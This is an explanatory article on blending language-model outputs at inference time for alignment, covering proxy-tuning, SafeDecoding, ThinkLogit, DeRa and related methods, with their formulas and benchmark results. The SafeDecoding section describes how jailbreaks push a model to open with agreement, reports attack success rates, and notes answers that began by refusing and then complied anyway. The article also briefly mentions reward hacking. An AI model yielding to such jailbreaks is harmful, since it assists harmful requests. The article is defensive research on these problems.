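# Blending model outputs at inference time: what training it avoids and what it costs in compute and latency

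## What does it mean to blend model outputs at inference time?

Blending model outputs at inference time changes what a language model writes without changing the model itself. Inference is the use of a finished model, as opposed to its training. As the model writes an answer, a program combines its predictions for the next word with those of another model and picks the word from the combination. The second model is usually one already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Developers hope the pair will behave like the second model while keeping the knowledge of the first, which is often much larger.

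Researchers call this practice inference-time alignment and often describe it as training-free. "Training-free" means that the person applying the method doesn't update any weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), though the models themselves were trained beforehand. "Alignment" can have a narrow meaning here. *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) uses it mainly to mean getting a model to follow instructions, rather than the broader goal of conforming to human values.

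### How scores become text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes the standard next step, in which a function called softmax turns the logits into the next-token distribution, a probability for each possible next token.

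probability of token w = exp(logit of w) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Taking the exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one. The resulting probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all of them changes nothing. Adding 1 to a single token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7.

A forward pass is one run of the model over its input, and it produces a probability distribution for the next token. The program then either takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, or samples one at random in proportion to the probabilities. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes both options. The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the loop with letters: the model produces "b"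 after "a", then "c" after "a b", then "d" after "a b c". Each token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so a method that changes a few early tokens can change the whole answer.

### Base models, aligned models and reward models

A model trained only on huge amounts of web text is good at continuing text but poor at answering people. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model of the same size with further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

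This further training, called fine-tuning, updates the weights again on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. The first stage, instruction fine-tuning, still trains the model to predict the next token, but the examples are now questions with good answers. Developers usually score only the model's predictions of the answer, so that it learns to write only the reply.

Preference training works on whole answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for an answer. In the most common design the reward model turns the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers into a prediction of which one a person would choose:

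probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores have an equal predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones until the predictions fit the human judgments as well as they can.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) expresses the goal as expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the model as it was before preference training. The model barely changes if the penalty is heavy, but with a light penalty it can exploit flaws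 in the reward model and lose coherence, which is called reward hacking. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, learn from the comparisons without a separate reward model, and developers now also train on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

All this produces an aligned model. From here on, "base model" means the model whose output someone wants to align, and "guidance model" means the aligned model that the program uses during generation. Papers also call the guidance model a nudging model, an anchor or an expert.

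### Four ways to combine two models

*Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods for using several models by when they combine them. A router can pick one model before generation starts, or a program can compare the models' finished answers. Blending combines the models' outputs during generation, token by token, and the program feeds each chosen token back to all the models. It differs from merging, which combines the weights of several models into one new model.

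Suppose a user asks how to make a fake credit card, and the vocabulary has only three opening words. "Sure" leads towards compliance and "Sorry" towards refusal. The table gives invented distributions for a base model, a guidance model and the guidance model's untuned version (the same small model before its alignment training). It then shows the result of applying each method to them.

| | Sure | Well | Sorry |
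|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Guidance model | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Untuned version of the guidance model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Average of probabilities, equal weights | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Average of logits, equal weights | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Logit offset | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Switching, threshold 0.4 | chosen | – | – |

In the formulas below, b(w) and g(w) are the probabilities that the base and guidance models give to token w. B, G and U are the logits of the base model, the guidance model and the untuned version of the guidance model.

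The simplest method is a weighted average of probabilities:

new probability of w = (1 − α) · b(w) + α · g(w)

Here α is the weight of the guidance model, between 0 and 1. With α at one half, "Sure" gets half of 0.50 plus half of 0.10, or 0.30. *When to Ensemble* (2025) describes this kind of averaging as among the most effective training-free ways to use models together. BlendIn, the method in *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026), applies the same formula only at positions where the base model is uncertain.

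Averaging can also take place one step earlier, on the logits:

new distribution = softmax[(1 − α) · B + α · G]

The logarithm of a probability can serve as the logit, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the resulting probabilities. For "Sure", the logarithms are −0.69 and −2.30, their mean is −1.50, and its exponential is 0.224. The same steps give 0.245 for "Well" and 0.374 for "Sorry". Dividing each of these values by their total, 0.843, gives the row in the table.

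The two averages give similar results here, but they differ when one model gives a token a probability near zero. If the guidance model lowers "Sure" to 0.001 and adds the difference to "Sorry", averaging probabilities still leaves "Sure" at 0.25, half of the base model's 0.50. Averaging logits cuts it to about 0.03. Averaging logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so a very low value from either model nearly rules the token out. This helps when the token opens a harmful answer, but hurts when it belongs to a fact that the guidance model was too small to learn.

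Blending logits also allows weights above one. In the example, an α of 2 gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.94, which is further from the base model's value than the guidance model's is. Averaging probabilities with the same weight would give "Sure" a probability of −0.3, which is meaningless. Liu, Guo and colleagues, who blend a model with its own preference-trained version, tried weights up to 10 on the credit card question. At a weight of zero, the response listed the steps. At one sixth, it disclaimed support for crime but still offered an overview, and at one it warned the user off. At ten it still contained a warning, but the words began to run together.

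The logit offset brings in a third model:

new distribution = softmax[B + α · (G − U)]

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) calls this method proxy-tuning and normally sets α to 1. The bracket isolates what alignment training did to the small model. In the example, that training cut the small model's probability for "Sure" from 0.40 to 0.10, so the offset also divides the base model's probability by four, from 0.50 to 0.125. It halves the base model's probability for "Well" from 0.30 to 0.15 and multiplies "Sorry" by 3.5, from 0.20 to 0.70. Rescaling the three to add up to one gives 0.13, 0.15 and 0.72. An average carries over everything in the small model, including gaps in its knowledge, whereas the offset cancels out whatever the tuned and untuned small models have in common.

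Switching does no arithmetic on the two distributions at all:

if the highest b(w) is at least τ, keep the base model's token; otherwise take the guidance model's token

NUDGING uses this rule, with a threshold τ that the user sets. In the example, the base model's top probability is 0.50, above the threshold of 0.4, so the program keeps "Sure" without calling the guidance model. With a threshold of 0.6, "Sorry" would have replaced it. The rule tests whether the base model is uncertain, not whether its answer is harmful.

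Under greedy decoding, the three arithmetic methods start with a refusal, while switching starts with compliance. With sampling, averaging the probabilities still produces a response that starts with "Sure" 30% of the time, compared with 13% for the offset.

The three arithmetic methods add scores token by token, which is a problem because two models may not have the same tokens. Chen and colleagues describe fixes, such as building a joint vocabulary from both models, and note that many other methods assume a common one. Gan and colleagues average over the tokens that both models share and rescale. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) mixes logits at equal weights across different vocabularies, in most cases for only the first six tokens, after which the base model continues alone. Six tokens were too few for a mathematics model, which refused and then complied, so the mixing had to run to twenty. Switching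 largely avoids the vocabulary problem, since NUDGING passes whole words from one model to the other.

### What proponents promise

The main attraction of blending is that one aligned model can be reused with many base models. Fei and colleagues complain that current practice instead requires separate alignment training for every model size in every family. *ALIGNBEAM* pairs a single three-billion-parameter guidance model with five other models, including specialists in mathematics, medicine and finance.

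Operators can also adjust the strength of the blend after deployment. Liu, Guo and colleagues point out that the weight can differ for each user or task, whereas ordinary training fixes it in advance. When Liu, Han and colleagues varied α from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions, answers grew steadily more truthful as α rose, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4, perhaps because stronger guidance made the model decline more questions.

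Blending also leaves the base model's weights unchanged. The model's owner can keep them private and release only output scores, as Liu, Han and colleagues recommend to companies. Blending still requires access to those scores. The GPT-3.5 interface returned log-probabilities for only five tokens and did not let the researchers continue a partial answer, so they could test their method on it only with multiple-choice questions.

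These promises depend on what alignment training changes. Fei and colleagues start from earlier findings that it changes a small set of mostly stylistic tokens, while knowledge and ability come from the original training. If so, a small aligned model can supply those tokens for a large one. Lambert rejects the strong form of this view. Base models trained by reinforcement on mathematics problems learn to write out long chains of reasoning and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests, which is more than a change of style. He allows that lighter training recipes may work by drawing out what a model already has. On that reading, blending is more likely to work for tone, format and refusals than for reasoning skills, to which developers of leading models now devote a growing share of their computation. Gan and colleagues favour blending but concede that inference-time methods are not yet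 effective enough to fully replace fine-tuning. They see these methods as useful where retraining costs too much.

We still need to establish what training a blend avoids and how much computation it adds at run time. Gan and colleagues write that guiding a model only at uncertain positions requires no training of extra models or functions. But each of the four formulas takes an aligned model as an input, and the logit offset also needs that model's untuned version. At run time, a token may require forward passes through two or three models instead of one.

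## Which models still have to be trained?

Gan and colleagues' method needs no extra training because someone has already trained a suitable aligned model. Other methods need models that nobody has published, so anyone who wants to use those methods has to train the models first.

URIAL requires the least training because it only adds a prompt to a base model. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. It puts the same text before every question, consisting of a system prompt that describes how the model should behave and as few as three sample questions with answers in the style of an aligned assistant. The base model imitates these samples. URIAL isn't a blend, since it uses no second model, but it is a fair baseline for blends because a guidance model that can't beat a good prompt isn't worth running.

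Sources disagree about how well the URIAL prompt works. On their project page, *Tuning-Free Alignment Methods*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) claim that URIAL outperforms fine-tuning and RLHF when the base model is strong. A later study apparently found that URIAL fell short of instruction fine-tuning, especially with more advanced models, and that the benefit of adding examples levelled off quickly, according to a summary by the software company PromptLayer, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs*. Liu, Han and colleagues add that such prompts tend to be long, which requires more computation and leaves less room for the answer.

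NUDGING and BlendIn need one aligned model, which the user can download. The logit offset needs two small models, one tuned and one untuned. Its formula comes from *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), which tuned small models on desirable text ("experts") and undesirable text ("anti-experts"). A token gets a high probability only if it is likely under the experts and unlikely under the anti-experts. The method made text less toxic and controlled its sentiment, and it worked with experts smaller than the main model, even when that model was GPT-3. Proxy-tuning kept the formula but replaced the anti-expert with an ordinary untuned model.

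The table below includes two more methods. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the base model to refuse harmful requests. ThinkLogit, from *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025), uses the logit offset to transfer reasoning skills, and its variant ThinkLogit-DPO trains the small model further. Results from before 2025 are labeled "history" because developers have long since replaced the models used.

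| Method | Models needed besides the base model | Training left to the user of the method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | None, only a prompt | None | 2023 (history) |
| NUDGING | One aligned model | None | 2024 (history) |
| BlendIn | One aligned model | None | 2026 |
| Proxy-tuning | A small model, tuned and untuned | None if both versions are public, otherwise the small model | 2024 (history) |
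| ThinkLogit | A small reasoning model and its untuned version | None | 2025 |
| ThinkLogit-DPO | The same pair | 78 million added weights in the small model, on 10,000 pairs of answers | 2025 |
| SafeDecoding | A safety-tuned copy of the base model | The copy, on at most 72 refusals | 2024 (history) |
| DExperts | Small experts and anti-experts | The small models | 2021 (history) |

### Proxy-tuning with somebody else's chat model

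In their main experiment, Liu, Han and colleagues trained nothing. They used Llama 2, which Meta had released in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B), each as a base model and as a chat model. Meta had already put the chat models through fine-tuning and RLHF. The researchers used the 7B chat and base models as the small pair for the logit offset, which they applied to a larger base model. They then compared the result with Meta's own chat model of the larger size:

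gap closed = (proxy-tuned score − base score) ÷ (chat model's score − base score)

Proxy-tuning closed an average of 91% of the gap for the 13B model and 88% for the 70B model across five measures. The table gives the 70B results in percent and the share of the gap closed on each measure. AlpacaFarm contains open-ended instructions, and GSM contains arithmetic word problems. ToxiGen measures how often a model continues hateful text, so lower scores are better.

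| Measure | 70B base | 7B chat alone | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97 |
| GSM, correct answers | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53 |
| ToxiGen, toxic answers | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121 |

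Results vary a lot around the average. Proxy-tuning did better than Meta's chat model on open-ended TruthfulQA, which offsets closing only about half the gap in arithmetic. More importantly, the 7B chat model alone would close about 76% of the gap by the same formula. Most of the improvement comes from having an aligned model, and running all three models gets the user only the smaller amount that the 70B model adds.

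Proxy-tuning changes more than tone. Liu, Han and colleagues compared the probability of each chosen token before and after the offset. On the arithmetic problems, the offset raised this probability by an average of 0.13 on the left-hand side of equations, where the model has to work out what to calculate, and by 0.06 on the right-hand side, where only one result is correct. On TruthfulQA, the probability rose most for phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth".

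The small model can also be trained for a particular task. Blending in a 7B model fine-tuned on 7,500 arithmetic problems raised the 70B model's score on GSM to 53.9%, compared with 32.0% using the general chat model. Fine-tuning the 70B model directly gave 67.9%. Someone who needs a particular skill may therefore still have a reason to train a model, but it can be a tenth of the size.

Blending worked less well for programming. Liu, Han and colleagues used a 7B version of Code Llama, which Meta had trained further on Python, to guide the 13B and 70B base models on two sets of programming problems. In three of the four combinations, the small model scored higher alone than the blend did. They suggest that extra general pretraining adds little once a model has specialised in a domain.

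### SafeDecoding and the first two words

SafeDecoding defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an aligned model to answer a request it should refuse. Xu and colleagues noticed that when a jailbreak works, words such as "Sorry" are still among the most probable openings, but "Sure" ranks above them. SafeDecoding uses a second model to make the refusals the most probable openings again.

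That second model needs only a little training. The developer takes 36 harmful requests from 18 categories, has the base model answer each one twice, and keeps only the answers that GPT-4 classifies as refusals, which gives at most 72 examples. The developer then fine-tunes a copy of the base model on these examples with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Xu and colleagues report that this took less than a minute for every model they tested.

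They used the model's own refusals because fine-tuning on public datasets tends to shift a model's first words. The only tokens both models rank highly might then make no sense in the sentence.

The program passes each user's question to both models. It goes down both models' rankings of next tokens until at least five tokens appear in both, and drops all the others. It then scores the remaining tokens using the formula for a weighted average of probabilities, with the safety model as the guidance model.

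Xu and colleagues set its weight α to 3. In the credit card example, "Sure" would get −2 · 0.50 + 3 · 0.10, or −0.70. "Well" would get 0 and "Sorry" 1.70. These scores aren't all valid probabilities, but a program that always takes the highest-scoring token uses only the ranking. The program does the same for the second token, and then the base model writes the rest alone. Two tokens can be enough because many jailbreaks work by getting the model to start by agreeing. Guiding the whole answer would also take longer and make the model too cautious with harmless questions.

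SafeDecoding cut the success rates of six kinds of jailbreak on Vicuna-7B, a chat model with weak safety training, from between 40% and 100% to between 0% and 9%. Llama 2's 7B chat model already resisted most of them, and the success rate of the most effective attack fell from 32% to zero. The method did much worse on Dolphin, a model whose developer had removed its safeguards. Xu and colleagues had to rewrite Dolphin's system prompt to get any refusals to train on. Even then, the six attacks succeeded in 24% to 100% of attempts.

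These figures somewhat overstate how well the defence worked. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases, and SafeDecoding works by making the answer open with such a phrase. They also had GPT-4 rate the harm in each answer from 1 to 5, which is a better test. For one attack on Guanaco, another chat model, the success rate fell from 100% to 2%, but the harm rating fell only from 4.34 to 2.54. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of 250 responses began with a refusal and then complied anyway. *ALIGNBEAM* ran into the same problem with its mathematics model.

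The safety model couldn't have replaced Vicuna. It also refused harmless requests, so it scored 3.46 on MT-Bench, which rates answer quality from 1 to 10. Vicuna scored 6.70 by itself and 6.63 when SafeDecoding blended it with the safety model. The blend also resisted some jailbreaks better than the safety model alone. One attack succeeded in 4% of attempts against the blend and 18% against the safety model.

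Since the second model is used for only two tokens, it adds little time. Xu and colleagues found that the defence increased the average time per token by 7% for Vicuna and 3% for Llama 2.

A developer may not need a new safety model for every base model. Xu and colleagues trained one on top of Vicuna, using refusals from several models, and combined it with Llama 2 and with Guanaco. It protected both about as well as their own safety models did. But this was an easy case for reuse, because all three base models belong to the Llama family and use the same tokens.

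### ThinkLogit and the value of further training

Reasoning is harder to transfer than a refusal because the guidance has to keep working over thousands of tokens. Zhang and colleagues tried it with their method, ThinkLogit, on Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model that rarely checks or revises its own work. Their guidance model had only 1.5 billion parameters. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made it by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on worked solutions from its large reasoning model, R1 (800,000 solutions, according to an earlier version of the paper). ThinkLogit's users don't have to train anything, but only because DeepSeek had already trained the guidance model.

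The evaluation covered six sets of problems in competition mathematics, science and programming. On average, the large model scored 35.0%, the small one 33.1% and the blend 42.5%. The models evidently complemented each other, though there had been little sign of this in the programming results for proxy-tuning. But the benefit was uneven. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the blend scored 19.2% and the small model alone 18.8%.

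Direct fine-tuning did much better. A version of the same 32B model that other researchers had trained on just 1,000 examples averaged 51.7%, and ThinkLogit closed 45% of the gap between the original model and that version. A version trained on 800,000 examples averaged 60.2%. But fine-tuning takes more hardware. Zhang and colleagues estimate that training the large model requires eight 80-gigabyte graphics processors, while ThinkLogit ran on the same two 46-gigabyte processors as the large model alone. ThinkLogit did reduce speed from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second, but the prototype ran its three models one after another, and the researchers expect that running them in parallel would recover most of the lost speed.

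Prompting did not replace training here. With one long worked solution in front of each question, the large model wrote longer answers but got fewer of them right.

ThinkLogit-DPO adds a round of training for the small model, using direct preference optimization. Both models solved mathematics problems, and each training pair matched a correct answer from one with an incorrect answer from the other. Pairs in which the large model was right trained the small model to leave the large model's output alone, while those in which the small model was right trained it to change that output more strongly. The training used 10,000 pairs and updated only 78 million added weights.

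The average score rose from 42.5% to 43.5%. Mathematics improved, but programming fell from 54.1% to 52.4%, probably because all the training problems were mathematical.

The blend's accuracy depended heavily on the data used to train the small model. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the blend scored 62.2% without further training of the small model. Zhang and colleagues tried seven ways of training it, and only their full mixture of pairs improved the score, to 63.7%, a gain of about five correct answers out of the 320 they scored. Training on only the pairs in which the large model was right lowered the blend's score to 51.9%, below the 57.2% that the large model scored alone. On this test, a team that uses a good public model without further training gives up little accuracy and may avoid reducing it.

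### Which models fit together

A public aligned model is useful only if its output can be combined with the base model's, which is difficult when the two models use different tokens.

Zhang and colleagues worked around this problem by matching each token to the most similarly spelled token in the other vocabulary. They do this once, in advance, so it doesn't slow down generation. Their small Qwen model then improved the mathematics scores of models from Meta, the Allen Institute for AI and LG by up to 25.9 percentage points. But the matching is approximate, because tokens with similar spellings don't always have the same role.

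*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead converts the models' predictions to a common unit, the byte. All text is stored as bytes, and each byte has one of only 256 values. Suppose the text so far ends in "hypot". To find the probability that "h" comes next, the program adds up the probabilities of all token sequences that begin with "hypoth" and divides by the total for all sequences that begin with "hypot". It considers only sequences that the model's own tokenizer could produce, which keeps the list short. Repeating this for every possible next byte gives each model a distribution over the same 256 values, so the usual formulas apply.

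They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, with a 1B OLMo2 model from the Allen Institute as the guidance model and the untuned version of that OLMo2 model as the third model. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the blend scored 76.6%, against 55.3% for Llama and 51.9% for the guidance model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the blend scored 59.5%, against 27.8% for Llama and 35.2% for the guidance model. Llama's MMLU score is close to the 25% expected from guessing on questions with four options. Llama could probably have answered many of the questions correctly but failed to use the required format, which the guidance model supplied.

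On AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions, the blend only matched the guidance model's score of 33.5%. The comparison doesn't include a directly tuned Llama, so it's unknown how much of the gap to direct tuning the blend closed. The method works only with tokenizers built by byte-pair encoding, which most current open models use. It is also slow, because it writes byte by byte and an English token averages about four and a half characters, so it takes several times as many steps as writing token by token.

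Even a model with matching tokens can't be blended if its owner keeps the token scores private. Liu, Han and colleagues had only five log-probabilities from GPT-3.5 to work with. They trained a 7B Llama 2 model on recent news articles and used it to update GPT-3.5 on current events, which raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 54.2% to 56.5%. The gain was small even though they had searched for articles about the test questions themselves. SafeDecoding would rarely work with scores for only five tokens, because it needs at least five that rank highly in both models.

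Zhang and colleagues point out that OpenAI's interface has a setting for raising or lowering the scores of chosen tokens. In principle, a user could send the offset that way without seeing the model's own scores. But the offset changes with every token, so each token would need a separate request, and the user would have to be able to continue a half-finished answer, which GPT-3.5's interface didn't allow.

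This weakens one of the main arguments for blending, that it works on models whose weights are private. People who can see all of a model's scores usually own the model or have downloaded it, so they could also fine-tune it, and their reason for blending must be cost or convenience.

Blending spares developers from training the large model, but it doesn't make alignment training unnecessary. If a public model already behaves as they want, they can rely on training that Meta, DeepSeek or the Allen Institute has paid for. If they need more specific behavior, such as following their own refusal rules, they will probably have to train a model themselves, though it can be a small one or a lightly tuned copy, as in SafeDecoding. Only the prompt in URIAL needs no aligned model, and it seems to work less well than fine-tuning.

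## Does a blend contain a reward function?

A blend can be steered toward high-reward answers without a separate reward model. Preference training makes high-reward answers more likely, so comparing an answer's probability before and after that training shows how strongly it was rewarded. This score is called an implicit reward, and it gives the weight in a logit average an exact meaning.

### From a reward to a pair of models and back

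Preference training starts from a reference model, usually one that has already gone through instruction fine-tuning. For a given prompt, let ref(y) be the reference model's probability of writing the whole answer y, p(y) the new model's probability of writing it, and r(y) its reward. Developers look for the p that maximises

average of [r(y) − β · log(p(y) ÷ ref(y))]

where the average runs over answers written by the new model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the reference model. The number β sets the penalty for moving.

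The best possible p is

aligned(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is the sum of ref(y) · exp(r(y) ÷ β) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. At a β of 1, an extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by about 2.7. At a β of 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000.

Solving this formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log(aligned(y) ÷ ref(y)) + β · log Z

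Substituting this expression for r(y) in the first expression also proves that the formula is the optimum. The ref(y) terms cancel, leaving β · log Z minus β times the KL divergence of p from the aligned distribution. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals the aligned distribution.

The term β · log Z depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so it cancels out of any comparison between two answers to the same prompt. The remaining reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the aligned model and its probability under the reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains this quantity directly by putting it into the usual formula for predicting which of two answers a person prefers. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2025) describes the aligned model as a by-product of training a reward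 model. Real training only approaches the optimum, so the reward calculated from a pair of models is approximate.

Now suppose someone wants a weaker penalty, β ÷ λ. The reward in the exponent is then multiplied by λ, and replacing it with the log ratio gives, apart from a constant,

ref(y) · (aligned(y) ÷ ref(y))^λ = ref(y)^(1 − λ) · aligned(y)^λ

The logarithm of this is (1 − λ) · log ref(y) + λ · log aligned(y), which is the logit average with λ as the weight of the aligned model. A weight of 2 therefore corresponds to half the penalty used in training, and a weight of 0.5 to double that penalty. Liu, Guo and colleagues derived this result and built decoding-time realignment (DeRa) on it.

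### Why it is only approximate token by token

The derivation concerns whole answers. A program can't list every possible answer to compute Z, so it applies the same formula to each next token and rescales the probabilities at every step. The resulting probabilities of whole answers can differ from those the whole-answer formula gives.

Suppose the reference model starts its answer with a or b, each with probability 0.5. After a, it writes x or y, again with probability 0.5 each. If it starts with b, the answer ends there. The aligned model differs only after a, where it writes x with probability 0.9 and y with probability 0.1. The table shows the result of blending the two models with a weight of 2.

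| Answer | Reference model | Aligned model | Whole-answer formula | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ax | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| ay | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| b | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

For the whole-answer column, "ax" gets 0.25 · (0.45 ÷ 0.25)², or 0.81. "ay" gets 0.01 and "b" keeps 0.50. Dividing each by their total, 1.32, gives the probabilities in the table.

The two models assign the same probabilities to the first token, so the token-by-token blend leaves a and b at 0.5 each. After a, the formula gives x a score of 1.62 and y a score of 0.02. Dividing by their total of 1.64 makes x almost certain, but half of all answers still start with b. The whole-answer formula raises the chance of starting with a to 0.62, because the answer with the highest reward starts with a. The token-by-token blend can't do this, since neither model's first-token probabilities show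 how much the weaker penalty will favour what comes after a.

Both methods reproduce the reference model at a weight of zero and the aligned model at a weight of one. Between those weights, the error in this example is small. At a weight of 0.5, "ax" gets 0.354 from the whole-answer formula and 0.375 token by token. Above one, the error grows quickly, and at a weight of 5 the figures are 0.90 and 0.50.

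The same problem arises when a program sharpens a single model by raising its probabilities to a power. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that rescaling at each step gives the same result as rescaling whole answers once only if the divisors multiply to the same number for every answer. In the example, they multiply to 1.64 for the answers starting with "a" and to 1 for "b". *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) identifies the missing factor as the expected likelihood of the completions that follow each token. This factor has less effect towards the end of an answer and none at the last token. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) proves that, with two common ways of discarding unlikely tokens, the divergence between step-by-step and whole-answer rescaling grows in proportion to the maximum answer length for some models.

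Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem on a blend in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They multiplied the probabilities that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave to continuations of "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". The product should favour physicists who also wrote books. Rescaling token by token put too much weight on "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after both prompts, and too little on "Carl Sagan". The researchers then compared whole-answer and token-by-token scores with GPT-2's probabilities for the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.96 for whole-answer scores and 0.09 for token-by-token scores. The test was small and used an old model and very short answers.

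Chan and colleagues correct the error with sequential Monte Carlo. The program generates many partial answers in parallel, weights each to correct for the step-by-step rescaling, and periodically copies those with high weights and drops those with low ones. With infinitely many partial answers, this gives the exact whole-answer distribution. Chan and colleagues found that using more partial answers can improve results. But *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that samplers of this kind, applied to sharpening a single model, miss their target distribution with realistic amounts of compute. Users of a blend will usually have to accept the approximation.

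### How close DeRa comes to retraining

Liu, Guo and colleagues trained models with the penalty β ÷ λ and compared them with blends of weight λ to see whether the two behave alike. Their 2024 experiments used models that are now outdated, but they remain a direct test of the derivation.

The first experiment used an explicit reward, which was 0 for a summary of 40 to 50 tokens and −1 for any other length. A small summarisation model was trained on this reward with a penalty β of 0.1, then either blended with its reference model or retrained with other values of β. The blended and retrained models earned similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar lengths.

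A second experiment used a larger model, a reward model trained on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, and weights from 0.5 to 10. Google's PaLM 2 compared summaries of 1,000 posts. Blended and retrained models had similar win rates, even at weights above one. Some of those weights also produced models that beat the original aligned model, which suggests that its training penalty was too heavy.

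Results were less favourable on another measure, how often each model gave a higher average log-probability to the summary that people preferred. The blended and retrained models agreed closely at low weights, but the gap widened as the weight rose, as expected from the derivation.

DeRa can also help choose a penalty for ordinary training. Liu, Guo and colleagues varied the weight for Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained with DPO, and found that answer quality stayed near its peak at a weight of one half. They then retrained the model at the matching penalty. The retrained model scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, against 7.37 for the original, but did better on a wider set of tests because it kept more of its ability in mathematics. This use of blending replaces a series of trial training runs, and the final model runs alone, without the doubled time and memory of a blend.

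### Following the reward and ignoring the reference model

Even a perfectly trained aligned model can assign a higher probability to an answer with a lower reward, because its probabilities are the reference model's probabilities adjusted for reward. Suppose the reference model gives one token a probability of 0.40 and another 0.02, and preference training changes these to 0.20 and 0.08. The first token is still more likely, although training halved its probability and quadrupled that of the second.

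At each step, Alignment-Aware Decoding (AAD), the method of Berdoz and colleagues, picks the token with the largest ratio of aligned to reference probability. This is the limit of a logit average as its weight goes to infinity. The ratio alone would be a poor guide, because a token with almost no probability under either model can have a huge ratio, while a word the grammar requires may have a ratio near one. AAD therefore picks only from tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the aligned model's most likely token.

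The researchers tested AAD on two Llama and two Qwen models with six preference datasets. They used a tenth of each training set to align a model with DPO and to train a small reward model, the "picker". A stronger reward model, the "oracle", scored the results. They trained the oracle on the full training set for four of the datasets and used public reward models for Skywork and Nectar.

Two of the comparison methods used about as much computation as AAD. One was best-of-two, in which the aligned model generated two answers and the picker chose one. The other was emulated fine-tuning at a strength of 4, with the reference model also serving as the base model, which is equivalent to a logit average with a weight of 4. Running the aligned model alone used about half as much computation. The table gives average oracle scores for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each dataset has its own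 oracle, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Preference data | Aligned model alone | Best-of-two | Logit average, weight 4 | AAD | AAD's win rate against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.27 | 2.22 | 81% |
| Argilla | 2.55 | 3.16 | 4.65 | 5.90 | 72% |
| OpenRLHF mixture | 4.93 | 5.60 | 6.84 | 7.60 | 67% |
| HH-RLHF | −1.08 | −0.91 | −0.98 | −0.34 | 57% |
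| Skywork | 13.64 | 14.15 | 15.57 | 19.27 | 72% |
| Nectar | 2.12 | 2.64 | 3.30 | 3.70 | 75% |

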